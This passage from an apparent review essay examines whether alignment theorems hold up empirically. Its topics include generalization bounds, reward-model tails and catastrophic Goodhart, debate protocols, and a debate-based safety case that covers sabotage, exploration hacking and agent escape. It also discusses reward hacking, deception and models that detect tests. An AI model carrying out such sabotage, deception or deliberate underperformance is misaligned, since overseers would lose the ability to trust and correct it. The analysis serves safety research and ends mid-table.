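Other researchers tested whether the quantities inside the bounds at least predicted which networks generalize better. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 networks, varying settings such as width, depth and learning rate, and compared over 40 measures with the observed gaps. Several measures based on the size of the weights predicted better generalization for networks that generalized worse, while some based on how much the weights could change without harming performance predicted well. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) objected that averages over many comparisons hide failures. When it judged each measure by its worst case instead, none predicted better than chance.

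These tests are a better model for validating alignment theory than most of the simulations that accompany it, because every measure could have failed and many did. They also show that a vacuous bound can still be useful. Even when the bound's value excludes nothing, the quantity behind it may rank systems correctly, and that ranking is testable.

### Bounds for language models in 2025 and 2026

Theorists can now compute non-vacuous bounds for language models, but the margin by which they are non-vacuous varies enormously. The usual measure is how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The table expresses this as the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a guesser just as uncertain, so lower is better.

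| Model | Random guessing | Bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 50,000 | 29,000 | 165 |
| Gemma-2B | 257,000 | 12,400 | 86 |
| Typical case in Finzi and colleagues | 50,000 | 45 | 7 |

The figures for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B come from *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), which counts a model's active features instead of its weights. The GPT-2 bound is non-vacuous only with a large calibration set. With 32,000 samples instead of 200,000, it is worse than random guessing.

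The last row is a rough calculation by Finzi and colleagues for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They evaluate their bound on a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The bound is much tighter partly because it addresses an easier question, how well the model would predict a fresh next token after the same contexts it trained on. Earlier bounds for whole new documents required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which ruined its performance.

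In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bound accuracy, which is closer to what users care about. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with a program checking each answer. Their guaranteed accuracies are within 6–11% of the fine-tuned models' measured accuracy and exceed the original model's by 9–51%. Exceeding the original model's accuracy is a more demanding test than beating random guessing, which a guarantee could do even if the fine-tuning had taught the model nothing.

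They got there by making the model's update tiny. They first trained a large update, then taught a second copy of the model to imitate the result using very few adjustable numbers, and rounded those numbers to five levels. With $m$ training problems and $n$ sampled answers to each, the main penalty is

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $C$ is the size of the update in bits. For an update of 7,000 bits, 64 answers per problem and their 456,285 maths problems, this is about 8 percentage points. An ordinary update was on average 14,796 times larger, which would make the penalty about 1,000 points.

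Zhu and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only if the model's users ask the same kinds of questions as those in the training set. For other kinds of questions, they assume a labelled set that played no part in choosing the model, which removes the penalty for the update's size. By the same reasoning, testing on 4,096 fresh maths problems would give a guarantee within about 2 points of the measured accuracy, which is tighter than the theory's. An ordinary test is therefore better for certifying a finished model, while the theory is more useful for explaining why training on some problems helps with others. Neither covers a deployed model in situations unlike its tests, which is the case that worries alignment researchers most.

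### How many bits agreement costs

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a conversation. There are $N$ agents, some human and some AI, and $M$ objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each agent starts with its own beliefs about the situation. They exchange messages until, with probability above $1-\delta$, any two agents' expected values for an objective differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The main lower bound is that there exist objectives and beliefs for which every possible protocol needs

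$$\Omega\bigl(MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

bits, where $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times".

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable". To see what the bound implies for an actual overseer, we need the constant, which the proof in Nayebi's earlier version supplies. Each pair of agents needs at least $\log_2\frac{1-\delta}{2\varepsilon}$ bits per objective. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$ that is 5.6 bits, and the totals are:

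| Overseers (with one AI) | Objectives | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 28 bits |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.7 megabytes |
| 100 | 5 | 18 kilobytes |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 3.5 gigabytes |

A choice between two answers gives at most one bit of information, so the bound for a single overseer with five objectives is 28 comparisons, and nobody hoped to align an AI with fewer. Even a million objectives would require less than a megabyte. The bound becomes prohibitive only when the number of objectives is astronomical, for example when every possible situation needs its own. Nayebi makes the same point and recommends agreeing on a small set of values. But the objectives in the hard case are unrelated to one another by design, and whether human values are like that is an empirical question that the theorem can't settle.

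The proof also doesn't establish the factor of $N^2$. In its hard case, each agent privately holds a random whole number, and the objective is the sum of the numbers, scaled down. The proof shows that any two agents need a certain number of bits, then multiplies by the number of pairs. But a single announcement can inform everyone. Suppose each of 101 agents announces its number to the nearest of 50 levels, which takes six bits. Any two agents then agree to within 0.01 after 606 bits, whereas the pair-by-pair count gives a minimum of about 28,000. If each message can reach only one agent, the agents can pass a running total down a line and then pass the result back, using about 3,800 bits.

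The scale is also a problem, because the framework requires objectives to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, no single agent's number can change the sum by more than 1/101, so the agents agree to within 0.01 before anyone sends a message. This case therefore doesn't need $N^2$, though some other hard case may.

Nayebi proves a stronger bound for a narrower class of protocols, in which the agents first construct shared starting beliefs in a particular way and each bit changes the probabilities only moderately. The bound is proportional to $MN^2(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$, where $D$ is the number of possible situations and $\nu$ is the distance between the agents' starting beliefs. There are about $10^{235}$ possible prompts of 50 tokens, so no overseer could finish unless $\nu$ is minuscule. If a person and an AI agreed within an afternoon, the theorem could still be true, because their agreement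 would show only that they weren't using such a protocol. An advocate of the bound would need evidence that real oversight does use such a protocol and doesn't generalize from one situation to similar ones.

Nayebi calculates that two agents with limited computing power, one objective and very lax standards of agreement might need about $10^{10^{13}}$ steps to agree, vastly more than the number of atoms in the universe. That figure comes from an upper bound on the time a particular procedure takes. The bound guarantees that the agents will have finished by then but doesn't rule out their finishing in a second, so only a lower bound could show that agreement is slow.

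Nayebi defends the idealized agents by arguing that if alignment is hard for perfect reasoners, it can only be harder for real ones. That's right for any given problem, but it doesn't show that hard problems are common. An experimenter can count $N$ and choose $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but the constants $M$ and $D$ depend on how finely someone divides up values and situations, and measuring $\nu$ would require both parties' beliefs about all the situations.

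### A floor that more data can't lower

Cao's *The Alignment Bottleneck* gives a lower bound on loss that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. Suppose a person might want any of $K$ things, all equally likely, and their feedback carries at most $C$ bits about which one. If the right action costs at most $\varepsilon$ and a wrong one at least $\varepsilon+\Delta$, then Cao shows that the average loss is at least

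$$(\varepsilon+\Delta)\left(1-\frac{C+1}{\log_2 K}\right),$$

or zero if that is negative. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\Delta = 1$ gives the 60% floor for 1,024 possibilities and three bits of feedback.

The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula because Cao gives each example its own freshly drawn target and gives the learner one piece of feedback about it. More data therefore adds feedback only about other wishes, whether the same person's or someone else's. If the person could answer three questions about the same wish, the feedback could carry nine bits and the floor would drop to zero. In RLHF, people give thousands of comparisons that all bear on a shared set of preferences. So the conclusion that "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound" holds only for labels that carry no further information about the target.

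The floor also depends heavily on the task. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an action is safe, $\log_2 K$ is 1 and the bound is zero at any capacity. Ten answers can be ranked in about 3.6 million orders, but two orders may differ on only one of the 45 pairs, so $\Delta$ is 1/45. With three bits of feedback, the bound then guarantees a loss of at least 1.8%, while ranking at random gets half the pairs wrong on average.

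Cao's proof requires every action that points to the wrong target to have a loss of at least $\varepsilon+\Delta$. This link between loss and identification is automatic when the learner has to name one of several categories. It can fail for an assistant that writes prose, since one good answer may satisfy people who wanted slightly different things. Cao says the link "must be validated for each task".

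The upper bound that Cao pairs with this lower bound is often vacuous. The usual penalty for a complex model shrinks as data accumulate, but Cao's limit on the complexity grows in proportion to the data. The two effects cancel, so the upper bound is always at least $\sqrt{C/2}$, with $C$ in nats. When $C$ is three bits, this is 1.02. The loss can't exceed 1, so the bound then excludes no possible loss, however much data there is.

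Cao leaves measuring the capacity to future work. Researchers could estimate how much information one rater's answers carry by asking questions with known answers. A rater who is right 75% of the time on two-way choices conveys about 0.19 bits per answer. But the lower bound depends on the most information that any feasible way of judging could convey, and observing how people judge now can't set an upper limit on that.

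### When the data follow the predicted trend

Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, runs experiments in eight small simulated environments. The theory concerns two agents, A and B, where A has more memory. A can tell more histories apart than B, and must send messages to convey distinctions that B can't make. Let $|Q_A|$ and $|Q_B|$ be the number of classes of history that each can distinguish. In one corollary, A is the AI, B is a human, and alignment requires at least $\log_2|Q_A| - \log_2|Q_B|$ bits per step. In an environment called Chain5, $|Q_A|$ is 781 and $|Q_B|$ is 289, so the bound is 1.43 bits per step.

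For each of 12 generated environments, Nixon searched for the lowest message rate that kept the distortion of the sender's intent below a threshold, and plotted that rate against this gap. The slope was about 1, and Nixon describes this in a figure caption as "confirming" the corollary. But the corollary only sets a lower bound on the rate, so any points above that bound would have satisfied it, including points on a line with a slope of 3.

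Another experiment, on Chain5 alone, suggests a simpler explanation. Nixon tightened the threshold as the history grew from two steps to five:

| Steps | Gap (bits per step) | Lowest rate that worked | Bits to number every history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.43 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 12 | 12 |

The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the set-up. Chain5 has five possible observations per step, so there are 31, 156, 781 and 3,906 histories of up to two, three, four and five steps. In every row, the shortest message that worked was just long enough to give each history its own number. The receiver's own knowledge, which the gap is supposed to account for, did not shorten the message.

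Sending everything could also produce a slope of 1 across the 12 environments. If the sender needs $\log_2|Q_A|$ bits and $|Q_B|$ doesn't vary much, the rate rises one for one with the gap. The intercept should be near zero if the required rate is the gap itself, and near $\log_2|Q_B|$ if the sender has to transmit everything. Checking the intercept would therefore have been a more demanding test than fitting the slope.

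The 1.43 bits isn't a reliable lower bound either, because it assumes that the agents encounter all the classes equally often, and in Chain5 they don't. Nixon calculates that an idealized code could convey everything with 0.29 bits per step if the agents act at random, and 0.08 if they act nearly optimally.

Nixon is candid about most of this. In an appendix, Nixon lists each claim alongside what the experiments bear on, and says that the plots "support the structural trend". Nixon also states that the paper predicts scaling forms and can't give a number for a specific person and language model, because nobody knows $|Q_A|$ and $|Q_B|$ for them. In Chain5, a program can find the classes by comparing every history under dozens of simple controllers. In the worst case, the number of controllers needed grows exponentially with memory, so Nixon proposes estimating the classes for language models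 by testing which pairs of prompts a model responds to differently.

Even with those estimates, the lower bound might be too low to matter. Under Nixon's formula, RLHF needs at least one comparison for every two bits of the gap, plus a term for accuracy whose constant is unspecified. If an AI could distinguish $10^{100}$ times as many situations as its overseer, the gap would be 332 bits and the first term would be 166 comparisons.

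## Measuring a theory's assumptions in trained models

Nixon's bound depends on two numbers that nobody has for a real person and a real language model. Similarly, many alignment theorems have a finished proof, and most of the remaining doubt is about whether any real system satisfies the assumptions. Measuring those assumptions is therefore often the most informative test. In the earlier example, a perfect check of the proof raised the chance that the proof and its assumptions were both right only from 18% to 20%. A measurement that established the assumptions would raise it to 90%, the chance that the proof is valid.

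Researchers can measure some assumptions directly, such as the correlation between agreement and reward in Shapira and colleagues' account of sycophancy. Other assumptions involve a quantity nobody observes, such as the true value of an answer. Researchers then measure a stand-in and need a further argument that it behaves like the quantity it replaces. Theorists also use idealizations that everyone knows are false, such as unlimited computing power. For these, researchers need to test how much of the conclusion still holds without the idealization.

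### Heavy-tailed errors in reward models

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether the KL penalty in RLHF can protect a model from mistakes in its reward. They write the proxy reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$, and light-tailed otherwise.

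They prove that if the starting model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. One way to see why is to move a share $10/t$ of the model's answers to ones that score above $t$, which raises the average reward by at least 10. The table gives the resulting divergence, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when the starting model's chance of scoring above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ and when it is $e^{-t}$.

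| Threshold $t$ | Share of answers moved | Cost with heavy tail $t^{-3}$ | Cost with light tail $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the model can get the extra reward by changing very few of its answers. In the last row, only one answer in 100,000 has changed. If the enormous scores are errors, the model's proxy reward has risen sharply while its answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

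They also give a reassuring counterpart for light-tailed error. If the error is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value rises without limit as developers weaken the penalty. This conclusion requires slightly lighter tails than the theorem states. An exponential tail counts as light, but the last column shows that gaining 10 units of reward takes about 10 nats however high the threshold is. If the penalty is less than one unit of reward per nat, a policy can always do better by increasing the error, so no optimal policy exists. The tails of a bell curve are light enough to avoid this.

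To find out which theorem applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 strings written by a Llama chat model. Pythia's scores on random tokens looked roughly like a bell curve, as did Starling's on Llama's text, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for strings that Starling scores highly.

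Strictly speaking, these rewards can't be heavy-tailed, because a model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so there is a highest score. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and treat heavy tails as an approximation. The practical question is then how much reward a policy can gain per nat of KL divergence from the starting model. If the starting model produces a string with probability $e^{-L}$, and the string scores $r$ above average, a policy that occasionally produces it gains roughly $r/L$ per nat.

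For the best string the search found, $L$ was about 1,340. Using that string 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model. With the same divergence, the model could restrict itself to the top one in 630,000 of its ordinary answers, which would raise a normally distributed reward by nearly five standard deviations. To raise the average by 10 with a divergence of only 0.1 nats, a string as improbable as the best one found would need a score of about 130,000, but that string scored 2.2. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, so it can't rule out a much better one.

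Another problem is that Kwa and colleagues measured the scores, whereas the reassuring theorem is about the errors. They argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, and that exceptions would be unusual. But one kind of exception matters a lot for safety. A reward model could give a score of 1 to an answer whose true value is −1,000. The error would be 1,001, but the distribution of scores would show nothing odd. To find such errors, people would have to carefully judge answers with ordinary scores as well as high ones.

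Light-tailed errors wouldn't be enough unless they were also independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice they aren't. In their example, true values follow a standard normal distribution. The reward model is exactly right except on middling answers, with true values between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. Almost all answers with extremely high scores are therefore middling ones with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value of these high-scoring answers approaches 0 as the score rises. It actually approaches 1, the top of the middling range, because a better answer needs a smaller error to reach the same score. Their point still holds, because selecting harder on the score eventually stops improving the answers.

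### Later measurements of tails

The 2026 papers on reward tails don't settle whether newer reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, cite Kwa and colleagues when they list reward-model scores among the places where heavy tails arise. But Kwa and colleagues measured nearly the opposite, so Zhang and colleagues are using a theorem about what would happen under heavy tails as evidence that they exist. In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and they made the rewards heavy-tailed artificially.

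In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate tails from real reward models separately for each prompt. But they scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum. The catastrophic theorem is about rare answers with enormous scores, so these estimates don't test it.

For anyone planning a new measurement, the most useful of these papers is Zhou (2026), *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, which studies toxicity scores instead of rewards. Zhou had four language models complete 30,000 prompts each and estimated the tail index of the scores. The index is positive for tails that shrink like a power of $t$, zero for exponential tails and negative for tails with a hard upper limit. When the scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, the estimates were 0.9 to 1.2, so the tails were apparently very heavy. After Zhou converted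 the same scores to log-odds and looked further into the tail, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs also appeared to raise its index from 0.69 to 0.97, but with 30,000 prompts the two estimates were 0.91 and 0.92.

Whether the reward is heavy-tailed therefore depends on the scale, and the theorem applies to the scale used for the reward in training. A developer who uses a probability between 0 and 1 as the reward has already ruled out catastrophic Goodhart. The tail index is also the wrong statistic for part of the question, because a lognormal distribution has an index of zero but is heavy-tailed by the theorem's definition. Kwa and colleagues' plots of the scores against an exponential distribution are a better check, though Zhou is right that the researchers didn't test whether their estimates were stable across thresholds.

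### Which assumption to blame

Kwa and colleagues' findings conflict with an earlier experiment, in which optimising a learned reward too hard lowered the true quality of the answers. This shouldn't have happened if the reward's errors were light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the errors weren't independent. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the OpenAI reward models used in the earlier experiment might have heavy-tailed errors even if open ones don't.

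A prediction never follows from a theory alone. It also needs auxiliary assumptions about the instruments and the conditions, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false. The physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it to knowledge in general. It is especially awkward for alignment theorems, because the defender of a validly proved theorem can always blame an assumption and go on recommending the theory.

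When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to blame an assumption rather than the theory. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They later proposed another planet to explain a similar discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but it turned out not to exist. Both explanations were respectable because astronomers could use them to work out where to look for the planet.

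Theorists can make a failed prediction harder to explain away by naming their assumptions in advance, and measuring some of them helps even more. Suppose that before an experiment, someone is 50% sure that errors are independent of true value and 90% sure that they are light-tailed, and treats the two assumptions as unrelated. The chance that both hold is 45%. If the experiment then shows that they don't both hold, the probability that independence failed rises from 50% to 91%, while the probability of heavy tails rises only from 10% to 18%. Independence is the more likely failure because the person was already confident about the tails, perhaps from measuring them.

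However, a list of assumptions made in advance can include only those its author has noticed, and the history of debate shows that an important assumption can go unnoticed inside another.

### How experiments changed the theory of debate

In debate, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge who couldn't answer it alone. Suppose one AI has written a large piece of software and the other claims it contains a bug. They narrow their disagreement to one function, then to one step, and finally to which version of a library is installed, which the judge can look up. If each claim rests on ten subclaims and the debate goes six levels deep, there are a million basic claims, but the judge has to check only one.

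In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) recount how the theory of debate developed. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They proved that a judge with limited computing power could correctly answer much harder problems than it could solve alone, provided the debaters had unlimited computing power. Nobody believed real debaters would have that, but the result might still have held approximately for them.

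Experiments with human debaters, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, showed how debate can break down completely. Dishonest debaters made obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find. In a mathematical version, the debaters are given a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. Both can run a quick test showing that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and asserts that none contains a factor. The honest debater knows that this is false but can't say which range to examine, because finding a factor would take far too long.

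A debater with unlimited computing power would find the factor, so the difference between knowing that an argument is wrong and knowing where it is wrong did not matter to the 2018 proof. The experiments revealed this difference, and theorists changed the protocol. The first repair, in 2024, required debaters to write out the complete argument, which gave up much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

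Prover–estimator debate keeps the efficiency. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, only has to give the probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns a reward proportional to his error, but only if she is right about its direction.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1, and if she does the same at the next level, he is off by about 0.01. In the original protocol, Bob would have to find the false subclaim at each level, and over four levels he would guess right about once in 10,000 debates.

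The new theorem assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim that arises and that the argument is stable. An argument has stability $\rho$ if its conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has $\rho = 4$. With a majority of 51%, $\rho$ would be 51. A proof with 100 essential steps has $\rho = 100$, since an error in any step invalidates the proof.

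Researchers could measure the stability assumption directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that $\rho$ is the solution to a linear program, so a computer can calculate it for any argument with a modest number of subclaims and a known structure. Someone could collect a few hundred real arguments, for example from AI research, write down how their conclusions depend on their subclaims, and count how many have a small $\rho$.

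Anyone measuring stability in trained models would have to use the current definition. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by defining stability in terms of conditional probabilities. The last three authors found and fixed it. Anyone who had measured stability under the old definition would have measured the wrong thing, which is a good reason to check the deduction before spending money on measuring the assumptions.

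The theorem also limits how often its assumptions may fail. Roughly, if each assumption fails on at most a fraction $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions, where $d$ is the depth of the debate, then Alice's answers are wrong less than a fraction $5\epsilon$ of the time once training has nearly reached equilibrium. With $\rho = 4$, a depth of five and $\epsilon = 1\%$, each assumption may fail on at most one question in about 410,000. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1.2 million questions without a failure.

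These conditions are sufficient but may be much stricter than necessary. Real debates might still work with far more failures, and an experiment that mixed in unstable arguments could measure how many. Instability alone also reduces usefulness rather than safety, because an honest Bob can still beat unstable false arguments. But that result only proves that a good enough Bob exists. The proof constructs him using a procedure that needs the correct answers, so nobody can run it, and a developer would have to show that ordinary training produces a similar Bob.

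### The debate safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what else a developer would have to show. They wrote it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the setting is an AI agent doing AI research in an offline data centre, and the main worry is that it will sabotage the research. The argument rests on four claims:

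| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the models to play the debate game almost as well as possible | A proof that efficient models can do so, signs that training has levelled off, and a guarantee that the models aren't avoiding strategies they don't want training to reinforce |
| Models that play this well rarely give wrong answers | A proof that debate approximates an exhaustive examination of every argument, trial debates to measure systematic human error, and evidence of stability |
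| The error rate stays low during deployment | Evidence that training continues during deployment and updates the models often enough |
| The remaining errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and a calculation of how many the agent could get away with |

Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for stability blank, and say that nobody knows how to get a robust guarantee against models that avoid strategies on purpose, which they call exploration hacking. They do suggest that developers test for it after training by holding Alice fixed and training Bob further to beat her. If her reward doesn't fall much, that is evidence that Bob hadn't been holding back, and Buhl and colleagues treat it as evidence about Alice too.

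The fourth claim determines how accurate the agent has to be. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible. An agent that takes 10,000 actions with a 1% error rate makes about 100 errors. If five bad actions are enough for sabotage, its error rate has to be well below 0.05%. For the theorem to guarantee even 0.05%, at the same depth and stability as before, each assumption could fail on only one question in 41 million.

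The safety case also lists "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine each piece of evidence. For example, an experienced researcher may know that a project is promising without being able to defend that judgement step by step, in which case debate would reject some true claims. Listing defeaters puts the reply to Duhem into practice, because a developer who publishes the list can't later present one of them as a surprise. The list may still be incomplete. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters who are honest and follow the rules can still disclose information they shouldn't in the transcript. The safety case covers sabotage, malicious code and the agent's escape, but not this threat.

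Experiments have tested little of this. According to Buhl and colleagues, several studies up to 2024 found that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters can see information that the judge can't. The benefit hadn't carried over to cases where the judge sees as much as the debaters, or nearly as much. Most of the experiments used the same reading-comprehension dataset and shallow debates, so they provide little evidence about how errors grow over many levels. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still described the central empirical question as putting their protocol's main ideas into training experiments with language models.

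The second claim assumes that an ordinary debate, which follows a single path, approximates the answer people would reach by judging every basic claim. This assumption looks testable now. A complete debate with three subclaims per level and five levels has only 243 basic claims, few enough for people to judge them all, so researchers could compare the two answers. If the answers often differed even at this size, there would be little reason to trust the approximation in debates too large to examine in full.

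### Sampling from everything developers want

*Alignment via Generalization* relies on a different sort of assumption, about what the tests represent. It uses a population of requirements instead of a single objective. Each requirement consists of a way to score behaviour, a distribution of situations and a maximum acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit collisions in hazardous situations, and another might limit how far the car departs from ordinary human driving.

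To use the guarantee, an evaluator draws 600 requirements at random, tests the finished model in 139 situations for each, and accepts it only if its average loss is acceptable on all 600. If the model violates more than 1% of the population's requirements by over 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, it has at most a 5% chance of passing. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works or how large it is.

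The guarantee depends on drawing the requirements independently from the right population. The paper suggests that an AI agent could generate requirements. If the population is defined as whatever a fixed generator produces, the assumption is true by construction, like the complete list of theories in the slot-machine simulation, but the guarantee covers only the kinds of requirement the generator produces. Defining the population as everything the developers want would make the guarantee cover what they care about, but nobody knows how to draw a random sample from that population. The paper contains no experiments, and its authors acknowledge that every guarantee is relative to the chosen distribution.

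Developers can check part of the assumption from their own records. They must finalize the model before drawing the tests. If it fails and they repair it, they need to draw new requirements, because passing the same 600 is then much weaker evidence. The test situations must also resemble real use to the model, which they don't if it can detect that it is being tested.

The weights are harder to check. Suppose "never help someone build a weapon" makes up 0.1% of the population. A model that always violates it but satisfies everything else would pass with probability $0.999^{600}$, or about 55%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which permits violations of up to 1% of requirements. Developers could give the dangerous requirements more weight or test them separately, but they would first have to know which ones are dangerous.

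Developers could estimate how many requirements are missing altogether by using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams independently list requirements, one finding 200 and the other 150, with 60 on both lists. The first team found 40% of what the second team found, so it probably found about 40% of everything. That implies a total of roughly 500, of which both teams missed about 210. The estimate is too low if the teams tend to miss the same requirements, because their lists will then overlap more than independent lists would. Two AI generators trained on similar text could easily have this problem.

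A company can check the generator against records of real failures, which don't depend on anyone's imagination. Suppose it has 40 incidents on file from earlier systems and finds that, in 30 of them, the behaviour violated a requirement the generator would have produced. The generator's coverage of such incidents is then about 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 86%. If the generator has access to the incident file, the exercise becomes calibration. The file also contains only failures that somebody noticed, in systems less capable than the one the company now wants to approve.

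## Predictions made before the measurement

A theorist who has already seen the results can nearly always find a version of the theory that fits them. A correct prediction is therefore stronger evidence for the theory when the theorist makes it before the measurement, though how much stronger depends on what the theorist predicts.

### What makes a test severe

A severe test of a theory is a test it would probably fail if it were false. The philosopher Karl Popper, who made the idea famous, admired Einstein for the risk he took with general relativity. The theory implied that the Sun would bend passing starlight by up to 1.75 arcseconds, while a calculation from Newton's theory gave half that. Astronomers who photographed the stars during the eclipse of 1919 could have found the smaller figure. Popper thought Freud's followers took no such risk, because they could explain anything a patient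 did.

In 1967 the psychologist Paul Meehl pointed out that more precise measurement made theories harder to confirm in physics but easier to confirm in psychology. Physicists predicted a number, while psychologists usually predicted only that one group would score higher than another. Almost any two groups differ a little, so with enough data a worthless theory has about a 50% chance of passing such a test. In an example Meehl gave later, a theory that correctly predicts which seven days in April will be rainy deserves more attention than one that predicts only that it will rain sometime that month.

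The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a claim passes a severe test when the data agree with it and the test would very probably have shown worse agreement if the claim were false. A curve fitted after the measurements usually fails the second condition. Some parabola goes exactly through any three measurements taken at different settings, so three measurements can't be evidence for a parabolic law. A fourth measurement can be evidence if the theorist calculates beforehand where it should fall.

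Suppose a theory predicts how often an overseer catches a cheating AI, and every rate from 0% to 60% seems equally plausible beforehand. A prediction of "less than half" has an 83% chance of coming true by luck, compared with 17% for "25% to 35%". The theorist also has to fix the theory's parameters before the measurement. The test is harder under conditions outside the range used for fitting, because almost any smooth curve does well inside that range. A rival theory that predicts something else also helps, since a result that both theories predict can't favour either. The theorist should say in advance which result would count as a failure, or someone could later call a measured rate of 40% "broadly consistent" with a prediction of 25% to 35%.

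Preregistration provides evidence that a prediction came before the measurement. Researchers deposit their hypotheses, planned analysis and decision rule in a dated archive before they look at the results. This guards against choosing an analysis for its result, which is easy to do without noticing. Someone who runs 20 independent analyses of pure noise has a 64% chance of finding at least one result significant at the 5% level.

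Preregistering a prediction doesn't make it riskier, because researchers can preregister one that would probably come true even if the theory were wrong. They can also preregister a poor measurement. If the data are already public, readers have to trust that the researchers hadn't looked at them, and even honest researchers may have read someone else's summary of the data.

### Does alignment get more expensive as models grow?

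Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, combines a toy model with preregistered measurements. Both concern the effort needed to bring some kind of failure below a fixed rate in a model of size $N$:

$$B(N) = aN^{\alpha}.$$

A model 100 times larger takes 10 times as much effort to correct if the exponent is 0.5, and 1,000 times as much if it is 1.5. Canale compares this effort with a budget that grows in proportion to $N$. Correction takes a shrinking share of the budget if the exponent is below 1, so "scaling helps", but a growing share if it is above 1, so the developer accumulates "alignment debt".

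The toy model has four kinds of failure: jailbreaks, sycophancy, reward hacking and deception. Correcting the first three permanently uses up some of the model's capacity, and nobody ever detects the deception. The simulation has two main results. In a world whose basic exponent is exactly 1, where the capacity needed for corrections should grow at the same rate as the model, corrections need more capacity than the model has by the 22nd cycle of doubling. In every world, the share of failures that developers have corrected falls as the model grows, but to them it appears to stay at 100%.

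Canale says both results follow from the chosen parameters. The first occurs because the exponent for reward hacking is 0.15 above the basic one, and the second because deception gets the largest increase, 0.30. If the increase for deception had been below 0.15, the corrected share of each new batch of failures would have approached 100% instead.

In separate measurements, Canale estimated the exponent for several kinds of failure, using training compute as the measure of effort. A verdict of "scaling helps" required the whole interval for the exponent, widened to allow for several analyses, to lie below 0.9.

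| Failure to correct | Models | Exponent | Widened interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
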